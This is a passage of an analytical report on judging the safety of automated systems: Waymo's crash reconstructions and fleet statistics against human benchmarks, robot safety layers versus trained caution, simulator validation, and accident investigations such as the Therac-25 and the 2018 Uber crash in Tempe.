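In 2021 Waymo simulated how its software would have driven in place of the human drivers in real fatal crashes (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*). The simulations drew on 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, of which 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist (Claims Journal, 2021). Waymo excluded crashes that its cars would not face, such as those outside their operating domain (Waymo, 2021).

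When the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict, it avoided every crash, though often it only had to stop at a red light or stay in its lane. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of crashes. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, it made another 10% less severe and made no difference to the remaining 8%, in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

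Many of the original drivers were drunk or otherwise impaired, so they were easy to outperform. In 2022 the team compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). In the 16 reconstructed conflicts that called for emergency braking or steering, the software prevented 12 collisions and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

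Waymo staff built the driver model, ran the simulations and wrote the paper. The model also starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. This isolates the emergency response, but it doesn't test whether an attentive person would have approached more slowly or anticipated the conflict. Waymo's software prevented two more collisions than the model did. If the two were equally good, both of those collisions would fall in Waymo's favour by chance a quarter of the time.

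The choice of crashes is a more serious limitation. The set contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so it can't include situations that people handle easily but the software handles badly, however many more years of crashes Waymo adds.

The engineering society SAE published the comparison in April 2026, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) give the same figures for the same 16 conflicts. Waymo's road record is now the better evidence for common types of crash, because its fleet drives so many miles. The stress tests on the commercial truck are more useful than the reconstructions for studying rare failures, because a search can find situations in which no human driver has ever crashed.

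### A constraint layer or a safer policy

Experimenters can also compare a safety constraint with learned caution. They make two copies of a robot controller, add the constraint to one, train the other to avoid violating it, and give both the same tasks. No built-in limit stops the trained copy from taking a dangerous action, so test results are the only reason to trust it.

In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding, an early form of constraint for learning systems. Engineers compute a "shield" from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield either removes unsafe actions from the system's options or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Its safety guarantee depends on the model. The researchers tested shielding on small problems such as grid worlds and a water tank.

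Researchers now face the same choice with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models in simulated homes. Each violation, such as touching a hot stove or knocking over fragile objects, added to a violation score. Training increased the penalty for violations while the average score was above a set limit and reduced it otherwise. The limit was a fifth of the score of a model trained only to succeed at its tasks, so the method accepts some violations.

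When the robot had to find an object, its average penalty for unsafe behaviour was 1.9, compared with 12.4 under the policy trained only to succeed, and its success rate was 87% rather than 82%. Its caution depended on training with hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without them, the average penalty was 5.0.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a constraint layer called AEGIS to an existing robot policy. A model that reads images and text names the most dangerous obstacle, other software locates it and fits an ellipsoid around it, and a barrier-function filter steers the robot's gripper clear. In 1,600 simulated runs, the share without a collision rose from 17% to 69%. Task success also rose, from 58% to 68%, because the robot less often knocked obstacles into its way.

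Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the layer has found the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Even so, 31% of runs included a collision. To remove noise, the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can make the ellipsoid too small. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

*SafeDojo* (2026) compared the two approaches and its own new training method on one base policy. The table shows results for 16 simulated tasks, first with the obstacle layouts used in training and then with new ones.

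| Controller | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.9% → 70.6% | 52.1% → 52.1% | 39.0% → 43.4% |
| AEGIS layer | 81.5% → 88.5% | 32.4% → 33.1% | 28.5% → 30.5% |
| SafeVLA training | 71.3% → 75.9% | 54.3% → 56.5% | 45.0% → 49.5% |
| SafeDojo training | 72.8% → 73.8% | 64.5% → 57.0% | 53.3% → 49.6% |

The constraint layer prevented the most collisions, but the robot also completed the fewest tasks with it. On one long task with the training layouts, the robot had no collisions in any run but never finished.

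In Hu and colleagues' tests, the same layer had improved task success. The base policies probably explain much of the difference. Theirs collided in more than four-fifths of runs, which left a lot of room for improvement, while the one in *SafeDojo* had already learned from collision-free demonstrations. Hu and colleagues also observed that the layer can push a robot into positions it rarely saw in training, such as unusually high above the table, from which the policy hasn't learned to continue. *SafeDojo*'s developers had an interest in their own method, but Tayal and Nambi (2026) found a similar pattern in *ShieldVLA* with a different barrier-function filter. That filter had a lower violation cost than SafeVLA in all five simulated environments, but completed fewer tasks without a violation in four of them.

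Both approaches still collided less often than the base policy when the obstacles were in new positions. The base policy also collided less often in the new layouts than in the original ones, so the new layouts were a mild test. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safely completed tasks shrank from about 8 percentage points to 0.1.

Changes in colour and lighting affected SafeVLA more. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the cost of finding and fetching an object rose from about 9 to 15 when the colours changed, still well below the 43 of the policy trained only to succeed. When Tayal and Nambi tested a small wheeled robot with new colours and lighting, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7. Their own training method did better, with a rise from 6.9 to 10.7. These costs are comparable only within one test environment, as *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) points out for SafeVLA. Neither team tested a constraint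 layer under the same changes. AEGIS also relies on cameras and learned image recognition, so there is no good reason to assume it would do better.

### Checking the simulator against reality

*SafeDojo* also tested each controller 50 times on real robot arms with a box in the way. The base policy completed 10% of the runs without touching the box, AEGIS 16%, SafeVLA 36% and SafeDojo 70%. Adding the AEGIS layer to the base policy had made safe completion less likely in simulation, but made it slightly more likely on the real arms. The difference on the real arms is only eight runs against five, and the tasks were not identical, so it may be chance. Still, engineers can't assume that the controller with the better simulated score will do better on a real robot.

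Engineers check a simulator by running the same scenario in it and on a track or a real robot, then comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their simulated motor controls until the simulated robot moved like the real one. They also converted the real robot's camera images into estimated object positions so that differences between real and simulated images would matter less. Their demonstration videos show the real robot avoiding obstacles during a pick-up task. This is evidence that training in simulation can transfer to a real robot, but it doesn't show how often the transfer fails.

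Small simulation errors matter most in close calls. Suppose a simulated car brakes from 15 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared and stops half a metre short of a pedestrian. If the real car brakes at 7.5, an error of about 6%, it hits her at roughly 2.6 metres per second. Engineers can check the simulator against thousands of ordinary stops but few real crashes, so they know least about its accuracy in close calls and crashes.

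Learned simulators introduce further errors. SafeDojo trained its policy inside a neural network that predicts video of what the robot will see next. This network builds each prediction on earlier ones, so its mistakes can accumulate over a long task. A second network estimates the chance of a collision. Given one moment with contact and one without, it rates the one with contact as riskier 91% to 97% of the time.

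More simulated miles don't correct a simulator's errors. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* mentions tens of billions of simulated miles. That is more than the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to estimate a death rate to within 20%, but their calculation assumes miles in real traffic. If a simulator leaves out black ice, another billion miles in it won't show how the car handles black ice.

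### Scenarios missing from the list

Even a perfect simulator can test only the scenarios that a person or program puts into it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that testers generally can't save effort by running only the hardest version of each scenario, because a driverless car that passes it may still fail the easier ones. The assumption that it will pass them is common in hardware testing, but it holds for driverless cars only if the car consistently chooses the best available response. Experiments on eight autopilots found that they didn't meet the conditions for the assumption.

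Testers can estimate how often a near miss will be of a type missing from their catalogue, using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. Suppose a company has sorted 10,000 near misses into types, and 50 of the types have occurred only once. The chance that the next near miss belongs to a new type is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. If the fleet has 4,000 near misses a week, about 20 will be of types the catalogue lacks.

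The estimate assumes that traffic and the car's behaviour stay the same, and it can't show that no types are missing. By the 3/*p* rule, even 10,000 near misses in a row without a new type would support only the claim that fewer than 3 in 10,000 near misses are of a new type. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts near misses into types. If it files "cyclist" and "cyclist carrying a ladder" under one heading, fewer types will have occurred only once, and the catalogue will look more complete even though the traffic was the same.

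## Crash and rescue records of systems in use

A self-driving car on public roads encounters situations that the designers of a simulation did not anticipate, at the rate they really occur, so its record avoids two of the main weaknesses of simulation. But nobody can observe how many crashes human drivers would have had in the same traffic, so an assessor has to estimate the number.

Waymo publishes such an estimate for its driverless taxis every few months. The latest, released on 24 September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts in the table follow from the differences and percentages Waymo gives, and they include every crash, whoever was at fault.

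| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. Chance can't explain a gap this large over so many miles, so any serious doubt has to be about the human benchmark in the middle column of the table.

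### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It then has to make the human and driverless counts comparable, because companies report far more of their crashes than people do.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025, they had to report any contact that caused property damage. Now they must report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the company's car struck something (Waymo, 2025). Many reports still describe trivial bumps. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

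*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, counted 648 Waymo crash reports over roughly 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had about 4.7 police-reported crashes per million miles in the company's 2024 data. The two rates aren't directly comparable because few people call the police about a scratched bumper, so the higher Waymo rate doesn't show that the taxis are more dangerous than human drivers. For this reason, Waymo's main comparison uses only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

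People also do not report every injury crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported nationally, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Waymo accepts that the true share may differ from city to city. It does not adjust the counts of airbag crashes or serious injuries. If people fail to report some of those too, the cars' advantage on these two measures is larger than the table shows.

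A second adjustment allows for where the taxis drive. Passengers mostly want to go to busy districts, where people crash more often than in quiet suburbs. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and gives most weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most. When the company introduced this method in October 2024, the benchmark for injury crashes rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

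Both adjustments favour Waymo, so the table shows how much of the result depends on them. It assumes that the location adjustment still adds 29%. Waymo's own rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles throughout.

| Benchmark | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| No location adjustment | 2.92 | 77% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
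| Neither | 1.99 | 66% |

The last row understates the taxis' advantage, because people leave some crashes unreported and the taxis work mainly in busy areas. The published benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

The main benchmark for comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers doesn't adjust for time of day, which puts Waymo at a disadvantage. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes a company study which found that people crash two to six times as often as average between midnight and 4 a.m. Waymo's cars do about four times as much of their driving overnight as people do. When Waymo's researchers matched the hour and day as well as the place, over 127 million miles, they estimated that the cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. More than half of the avoided crashes were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

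The benchmark excludes freeways, where people crash less often per mile. Waymo has begun driving on freeways, and if its total includes those miles, the benchmark is too high. The effect should be small so far. For example, if a tenth of the miles were on freeways, and freeways had half the crash rate of other roads, the correct benchmark would be 5% lower.

Crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, and an airbag goes off in a crash whether or not the car is empty. This addresses another objection, that a taxi travelling between passengers has nobody inside to injure.

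It is harder to decide which drivers a driverless car should beat. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars with worn brakes. It is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the taxis prevent by replacing average driving, but it doesn't show that they are safer than a sober, rested person in a new car. Nobody records how many miles such people drive, and the best evidence is still Waymo's simulated comparison with an attentive driver, in which the software did only slightly better.

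### Two fatal crashes

At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page from a Texas law firm, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026. Two fall within the period, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. The third was in Dallas in August 2026.

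Two deaths where three were expected is no evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 42% chance of two or fewer deaths over this distance. Counting one death per crash, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true rate runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the human rate to well over twice that rate. If nobody had died, 275 million miles would support a claim that Waymo is no worse than human drivers, and its mileage is now close to that. After two deaths, the claim requires about 578 million miles.

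The expected figure of three is also rough. The national rate combines city streets with country roads and freeways, and a company study that Awan describes found that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If a fatal crash typically involves 1.5 vehicles and kills one person, the expected figure for human drivers over Waymo's distance would be between four and five fatal crashes. The chance of seeing two or fewer would then be 18%, still far too high to rule out luck.

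The same mismatch affects less serious crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashes per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

The Waymo may have done nothing wrong in either fatal crash. Early reports did not blame it in San Francisco. In Tempe, by the company's account, a motorcycle ran into the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another vehicle then struck the rider. But many human drivers in fatal crashes are blameless too, so an analyst who removes the crashes that weren't Waymo's fault must also remove the blameless drivers from the benchmark. If that halved the expected number from three to 1.5, a fleet no better than human drivers would still have a 22% chance of causing no deaths.

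Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its figure for serious injuries is much firmer. There were three such crashes against an expected 58, so if the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The count depends on police reports, and Waymo classes a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time, so a few crashes may be added later. Even with three more, the reduction would be about 90%.

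Deaths may not have fallen as much as serious injuries. One of Waymo's three serious crashes was in the Phoenix area and two were in San Francisco, so the fatal crashes in Tempe and San Francisco are presumably two of the three. For human drivers, the figures above imply that about one serious crash in fifteen is fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but such a pattern could arise because careful driving prevents many ordinary crashes and does little for a car that someone hits at very high speed.

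### What the insurers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own count, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total. The IIHS researchers instead read the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they kept a crash if an airbag went off, and marked one as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

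Only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads passed this test. Waymo's cars had 64 of them while driving without a human, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. A large error in either method would probably have made the two results differ, so their agreement is good evidence that the benchmark for injury crashes is roughly right.

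The results differed much more between cities. The cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes than people in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, though over a small number of miles. Waymo says the San Francisco figure is lower partly because Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. The company gave the same reason in June 2025 when it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website and left them in a downloadable file for researchers. The reason is sound, but the change also removed from the website the measure on which the cars had the smallest advantage.

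The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo. Its crash counts come from the company's reports to the regulator, and its mileage figures come from the company. Teoh and Kidd, who report the full study with Riexinger in *Rise of the machines* (2026), had earlier written a checklist for such research with Waymo staff. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger also warn that reading every crash report by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

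Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports or the regulator's definition of a crash. If a taxi damages someone's car, the owner has a financial reason to claim, even for a small dent. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare other people's claims against the taxis with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo reports that in 3.8 million miles, the taxis had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

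That second study also tested whether the benefit comes only from using new cars. Compared with people driving models from 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. New cars had roughly a seventh fewer property damage claims than old ones and a fifth fewer injury claims, but this explains little of Waymo's advantage. Claims measure legal responsibility more than danger, so they would not show a driving habit that made other drivers crash without making Waymo liable.

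### Crashes that driverless cars still have

The cars have eliminated some kinds of injury crash almost completely and others much less.

| Injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles crossing or turning at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

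Most of the rear-end crashes that Waymo's cars still have are other people's mistakes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. The 40% drop suggests that needless braking isn't common enough to cancel out the benefits of smoother driving, though it may have caused some of the remaining crashes.

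Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) looked at 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and might plausibly have been to blame. The reviewers based this breakdown on Waymo's own descriptions, so it is less reliable than the totals. They judged that Waymo's mistakes were almost always ones of excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place.

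Waymo's crash statistics can miss the harm from a car's mistake when nothing touches that car. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge after a routing error. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The company's comparison with human drivers leaves out this crash because it counts only those in which something touches the Waymo. The human benchmark has the same gap, because police records don't list an untouched car as a crashed vehicle. But if driverless cars stop in moving traffic more often than human drivers do, the comparison leaves out more of the harm they cause.

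Researchers who lack mileage figures can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. This method covers every company, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash, and its results are easy to misread. Waymo's taxis have about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as expected from human drivers. These crashes still make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers, because the other types have fallen further. A reader who saw only the shares could conclude that the taxis are nearly three times as prone to rear-end crashes.

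### Fleets that publish less

Companies must report their cars' crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. According to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The institute's count included 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and ten by Amazon's Zoox, but nobody can calculate either company's crash rate without its mileage.

Raw crash totals make the largest fleet look worst. Reyes counts 1,434 automated-driving crashes in the federal file for June 2025 to July 2026. Waymo vehicles were involved in 1,200 of them, mainly because Waymo drives much more than any other company.

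Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Tesla has not disclosed the mileage needed to judge this record. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so by the 3/*p* rule a fleet would need to drive about 0.9 million miles without an injury crash to show that it is no worse than they are. To show that it matches Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.52 per million, it would need about 5.8 million. Tesla also redacts the crash descriptions in its reports, so outsiders cannot judge who made the mistake or whether a minor bump was nearly a more serious crash.

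Tesla's crash figures for privately owned cars measure the software and its human supervisor together, because a person has to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. Like a safety driver in a test car, that person may be preventing the crashes that an assessor needs to know about to judge the software alone.

Zoox had five injury crashes in the same months, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small cities, had two. These counts include crashes with a safety driver on board. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

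China's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. Over that distance, a fleet would have about 80 injury crashes at Waymo's rate and about 445 at the rate of Waymo's human benchmark. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors remove the public's posts about such incidents. The mileage shows that the service can operate on a large scale, but it is almost no evidence of safety.

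Even Waymo's disclosures leave gaps. Its mileage file lists cities but not software versions, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular release made the cars better or worse. To calculate crash rates for each of four cities over eleven months, the insurance-pricing study estimated the miles from each city's share of Waymo's total since the service began, which gave Phoenix 40% of the driving. Waymo's later totals show that Phoenix had only about 26% of new miles in those cities in the first half of 2026, because the service was growing faster elsewhere. The estimate would therefore make Phoenix look safer than it is and Austin, where the service was growing quickly, look more dangerous.

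As long as disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose more expose themselves to more criticism. Critics can examine every Waymo crash because the company publishes the dates and locations, but they can learn little from another company's redacted reports. Quartz notes calls for more independent evaluation of Waymo, since so much of the data comes from the company. A rule requiring every operator to report its driverless miles would help more than another study of Waymo.

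### Pilots saved by automatic ground avoidance

A fleet's record measures the whole machine and the people who run it. Waymo's results depend on its sensors and driving software, the remote staff who advise the cars, the mechanics, and the choice of cities. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* found that, of 45 serious crashes, the one most clearly attributable to the company happened when a front wheel came off. That crash counts against the taxis just as a software error would, and the record doesn't isolate the safety monitor's contribution.

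Protective functions in vehicles that people drive or fly provide evidence of how well a single safeguard works. The clearest example is the system that pulls an F-16 up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive.

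It is usually hard to verify that a safety system saved someone, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. This system's rescues are easier to verify because it waits until the last 1.5 seconds, when a pilot has almost no time left to recover on his own. If flight data and the pilot's own account show that he was unconscious or had lost track of which way was up, he would almost certainly have died without the system.

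A list of rescues doesn't give a system's coverage, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent. Suppose a system had 12 rescues, but four equipped aircraft had also flown into the ground. Its coverage would be about 75%. Even with no such crashes, 12 rescues would show only that coverage is above 78%, at 95% confidence. The rescues also aren't evidence of protection against other dangers. A ground-collision system doesn't help a pilot whose engine fails or who collides with another aircraft.

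### Automatic emergency braking

Ordinary cars offer far more data. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted, which happens much more often than an F-16 pulls itself up. Because usually nobody can say whether the driver would have stopped in time, researchers compare large groups of cars with and without the system.

PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool their data, reported in 2025 that automatic emergency braking cut crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. It cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by only 9%. The larger reduction in newer models shows that the technology has improved, although newer cars also differ in other ways. The 9% figure is a reason not to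 assume that a system which detects cars reliably will also detect people.

According to Waymo, rear-end striking crashes make up about a quarter of all crashes, so halving them would prevent roughly one crash in eight. A driver who read "50% fewer crashes" in a brochure and paid less attention at junctions could easily lose that benefit.

A comparison of crashes in cars with and without a system has to account for how much each group drives. One common method, induced exposure, does this without mileage data by counting crashes that the system shouldn't affect. If two groups of cars are hit from behind equally often, they have probably spent similar amounts of time in traffic. Suppose each group is hit from behind 100 times, but cars without the system run into others 100 times and cars with it do so 50 times. The estimated reduction in crashes into other cars is 50%.

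False braking can make this method overstate the system's benefit. If the equipped cars sometimes brake unnecessarily and are hit from behind 120 times instead of 100, an analyst will conclude that they drove 20% further. The estimated reduction then rises to 58%, although the system has caused 20 extra crashes. To avoid this, the analyst needs actual mileage or a different kind of crash for comparison.

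Automated systems sometimes brake needlessly. NHTSA has investigated complaints of this in Tesla and Honda models, and Understanding AI describes a couple of crashes in which someone ran into a Waymo that may have braked needlessly. Such braking endangers people even if the system prevents more crashes than it causes. The PARTS percentages can't show whether it does, because they cover crashes into the vehicle ahead, not crashes in which the braking car is hit from behind.

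### Limits on how an airliner can fly

Flight-envelope protection has the longest record of the three, having entered airline service with the Airbus A320 in 1988. In most modern Airbus aircraft, computers relay the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces. If a pilot pulls back too hard, the computers stop the nose from rising before the aircraft stalls, and they also limit how steeply it can bank. This is a safety constraint, but it applies to a human instead of a main controller.

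Airbus publishes accident rates for successive generations of jets. The fourth generation, which it defines by flight-envelope protection, has a fatal loss-of-control accident rate several times lower than the third. These limits are designed to prevent loss of control, so a lower rate is what we would expect if they work.

It is much less certain how much of the fourth generation's lower accident rate is due to the limits themselves. Newer jets also have better displays, more reliable engines and better warnings of bad weather. Airlines improved their training over the same decades, and older jets tend to end up with poorer airlines that have less money for maintenance. An Airbus normally prevents pilots from exceeding its limits, while the Boeing 777 makes the controls heavier but lets a pilot exceed them by pushing harder. Both are fourth-generation jets, so that generation's accident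 rate can't show which approach is safer.

A fairer comparison would use similar flights by the same airlines in the same years, some in aircraft with the protection and some without. But fatal loss of control is now so rare that there would be few accidents to compare. If the rate were one in 10 million flights without the protection and a quarter of that with it, the expected number of accidents over 20 million flights in each group would be 2 without it and 0.5 with it. Even a benefit this large would usually be indistinguishable from chance.

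The protection also depends on its sensors. When ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic in 2009, the computers turned off the stall protection because their airspeed data was no longer reliable, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Accident rates by aircraft generation include such cases, so they reflect how the protection performs in service, including when its sensors fail.

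## What accident investigations show

The accident rate for a generation of jets includes crashes like the one over the Atlantic in 2009, but doesn't explain them. Investigators start with a single crash and work back through recordings, wreckage and design documents. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this without assigning blame, while NHTSA looks for defects and can require a company to recall its vehicles. Their reports often identify the safety constraint or good record that people had relied on, and explain why it didn't protect them.

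### Interlocks that gave way to software

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993, largely from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. Without the target in place, the strong beam could kill the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. AECL left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

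In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within the about eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. Part of the software missed the correction, and the patient received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose. The same fault injured another patient there three weeks later. A different fault caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. The software skipped a position check whenever a one-byte counter read zero, and the counter rolled over to zero after 255, much like the speed monitor that stores its result in 16 bits.

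AECL had reused software from its older machines. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company left out programming errors because it assumed that testing and years of use had removed most of them. Yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹.

After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same editing fault in his Therac-20. New students there had often blown fuses by typing in unusual ways, but the interlocks had kept the beam off. The Therac-20's good record therefore depended on both its software and its interlocks, and AECL had carried over only the software to the Therac-25.

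### Emergency braking that Uber switched off

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the companies' reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands.

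Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
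| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

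Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no danger. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, and by then it couldn't. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 miles per hour. It hit her at 39. Braking at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 miles per hour, if the brakes had reached full force at once. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35.

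Volvo simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Because Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, the results probably overstate how well its system would have performed. Even so, the NTSB found that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, so the conflict between the two systems could evidently be resolved.

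That left the human operator as the main safeguard. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and on this trip she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked recordings of the remaining operators. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

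Uber's fleet had covered this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. By the 3/*p* rule, even that many miles without a death would support only a claim of fewer than about 540 deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly 500 times the rate for human drivers.

### A delivery drone without landing switches

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air, four minutes apart, at a test range in Oregon. One fell from 217 feet and the other from 183. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause, a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. In a statement carried by DroneDJ (2025), the NTSB said the drones' software had "erroneously determined they had touched down".

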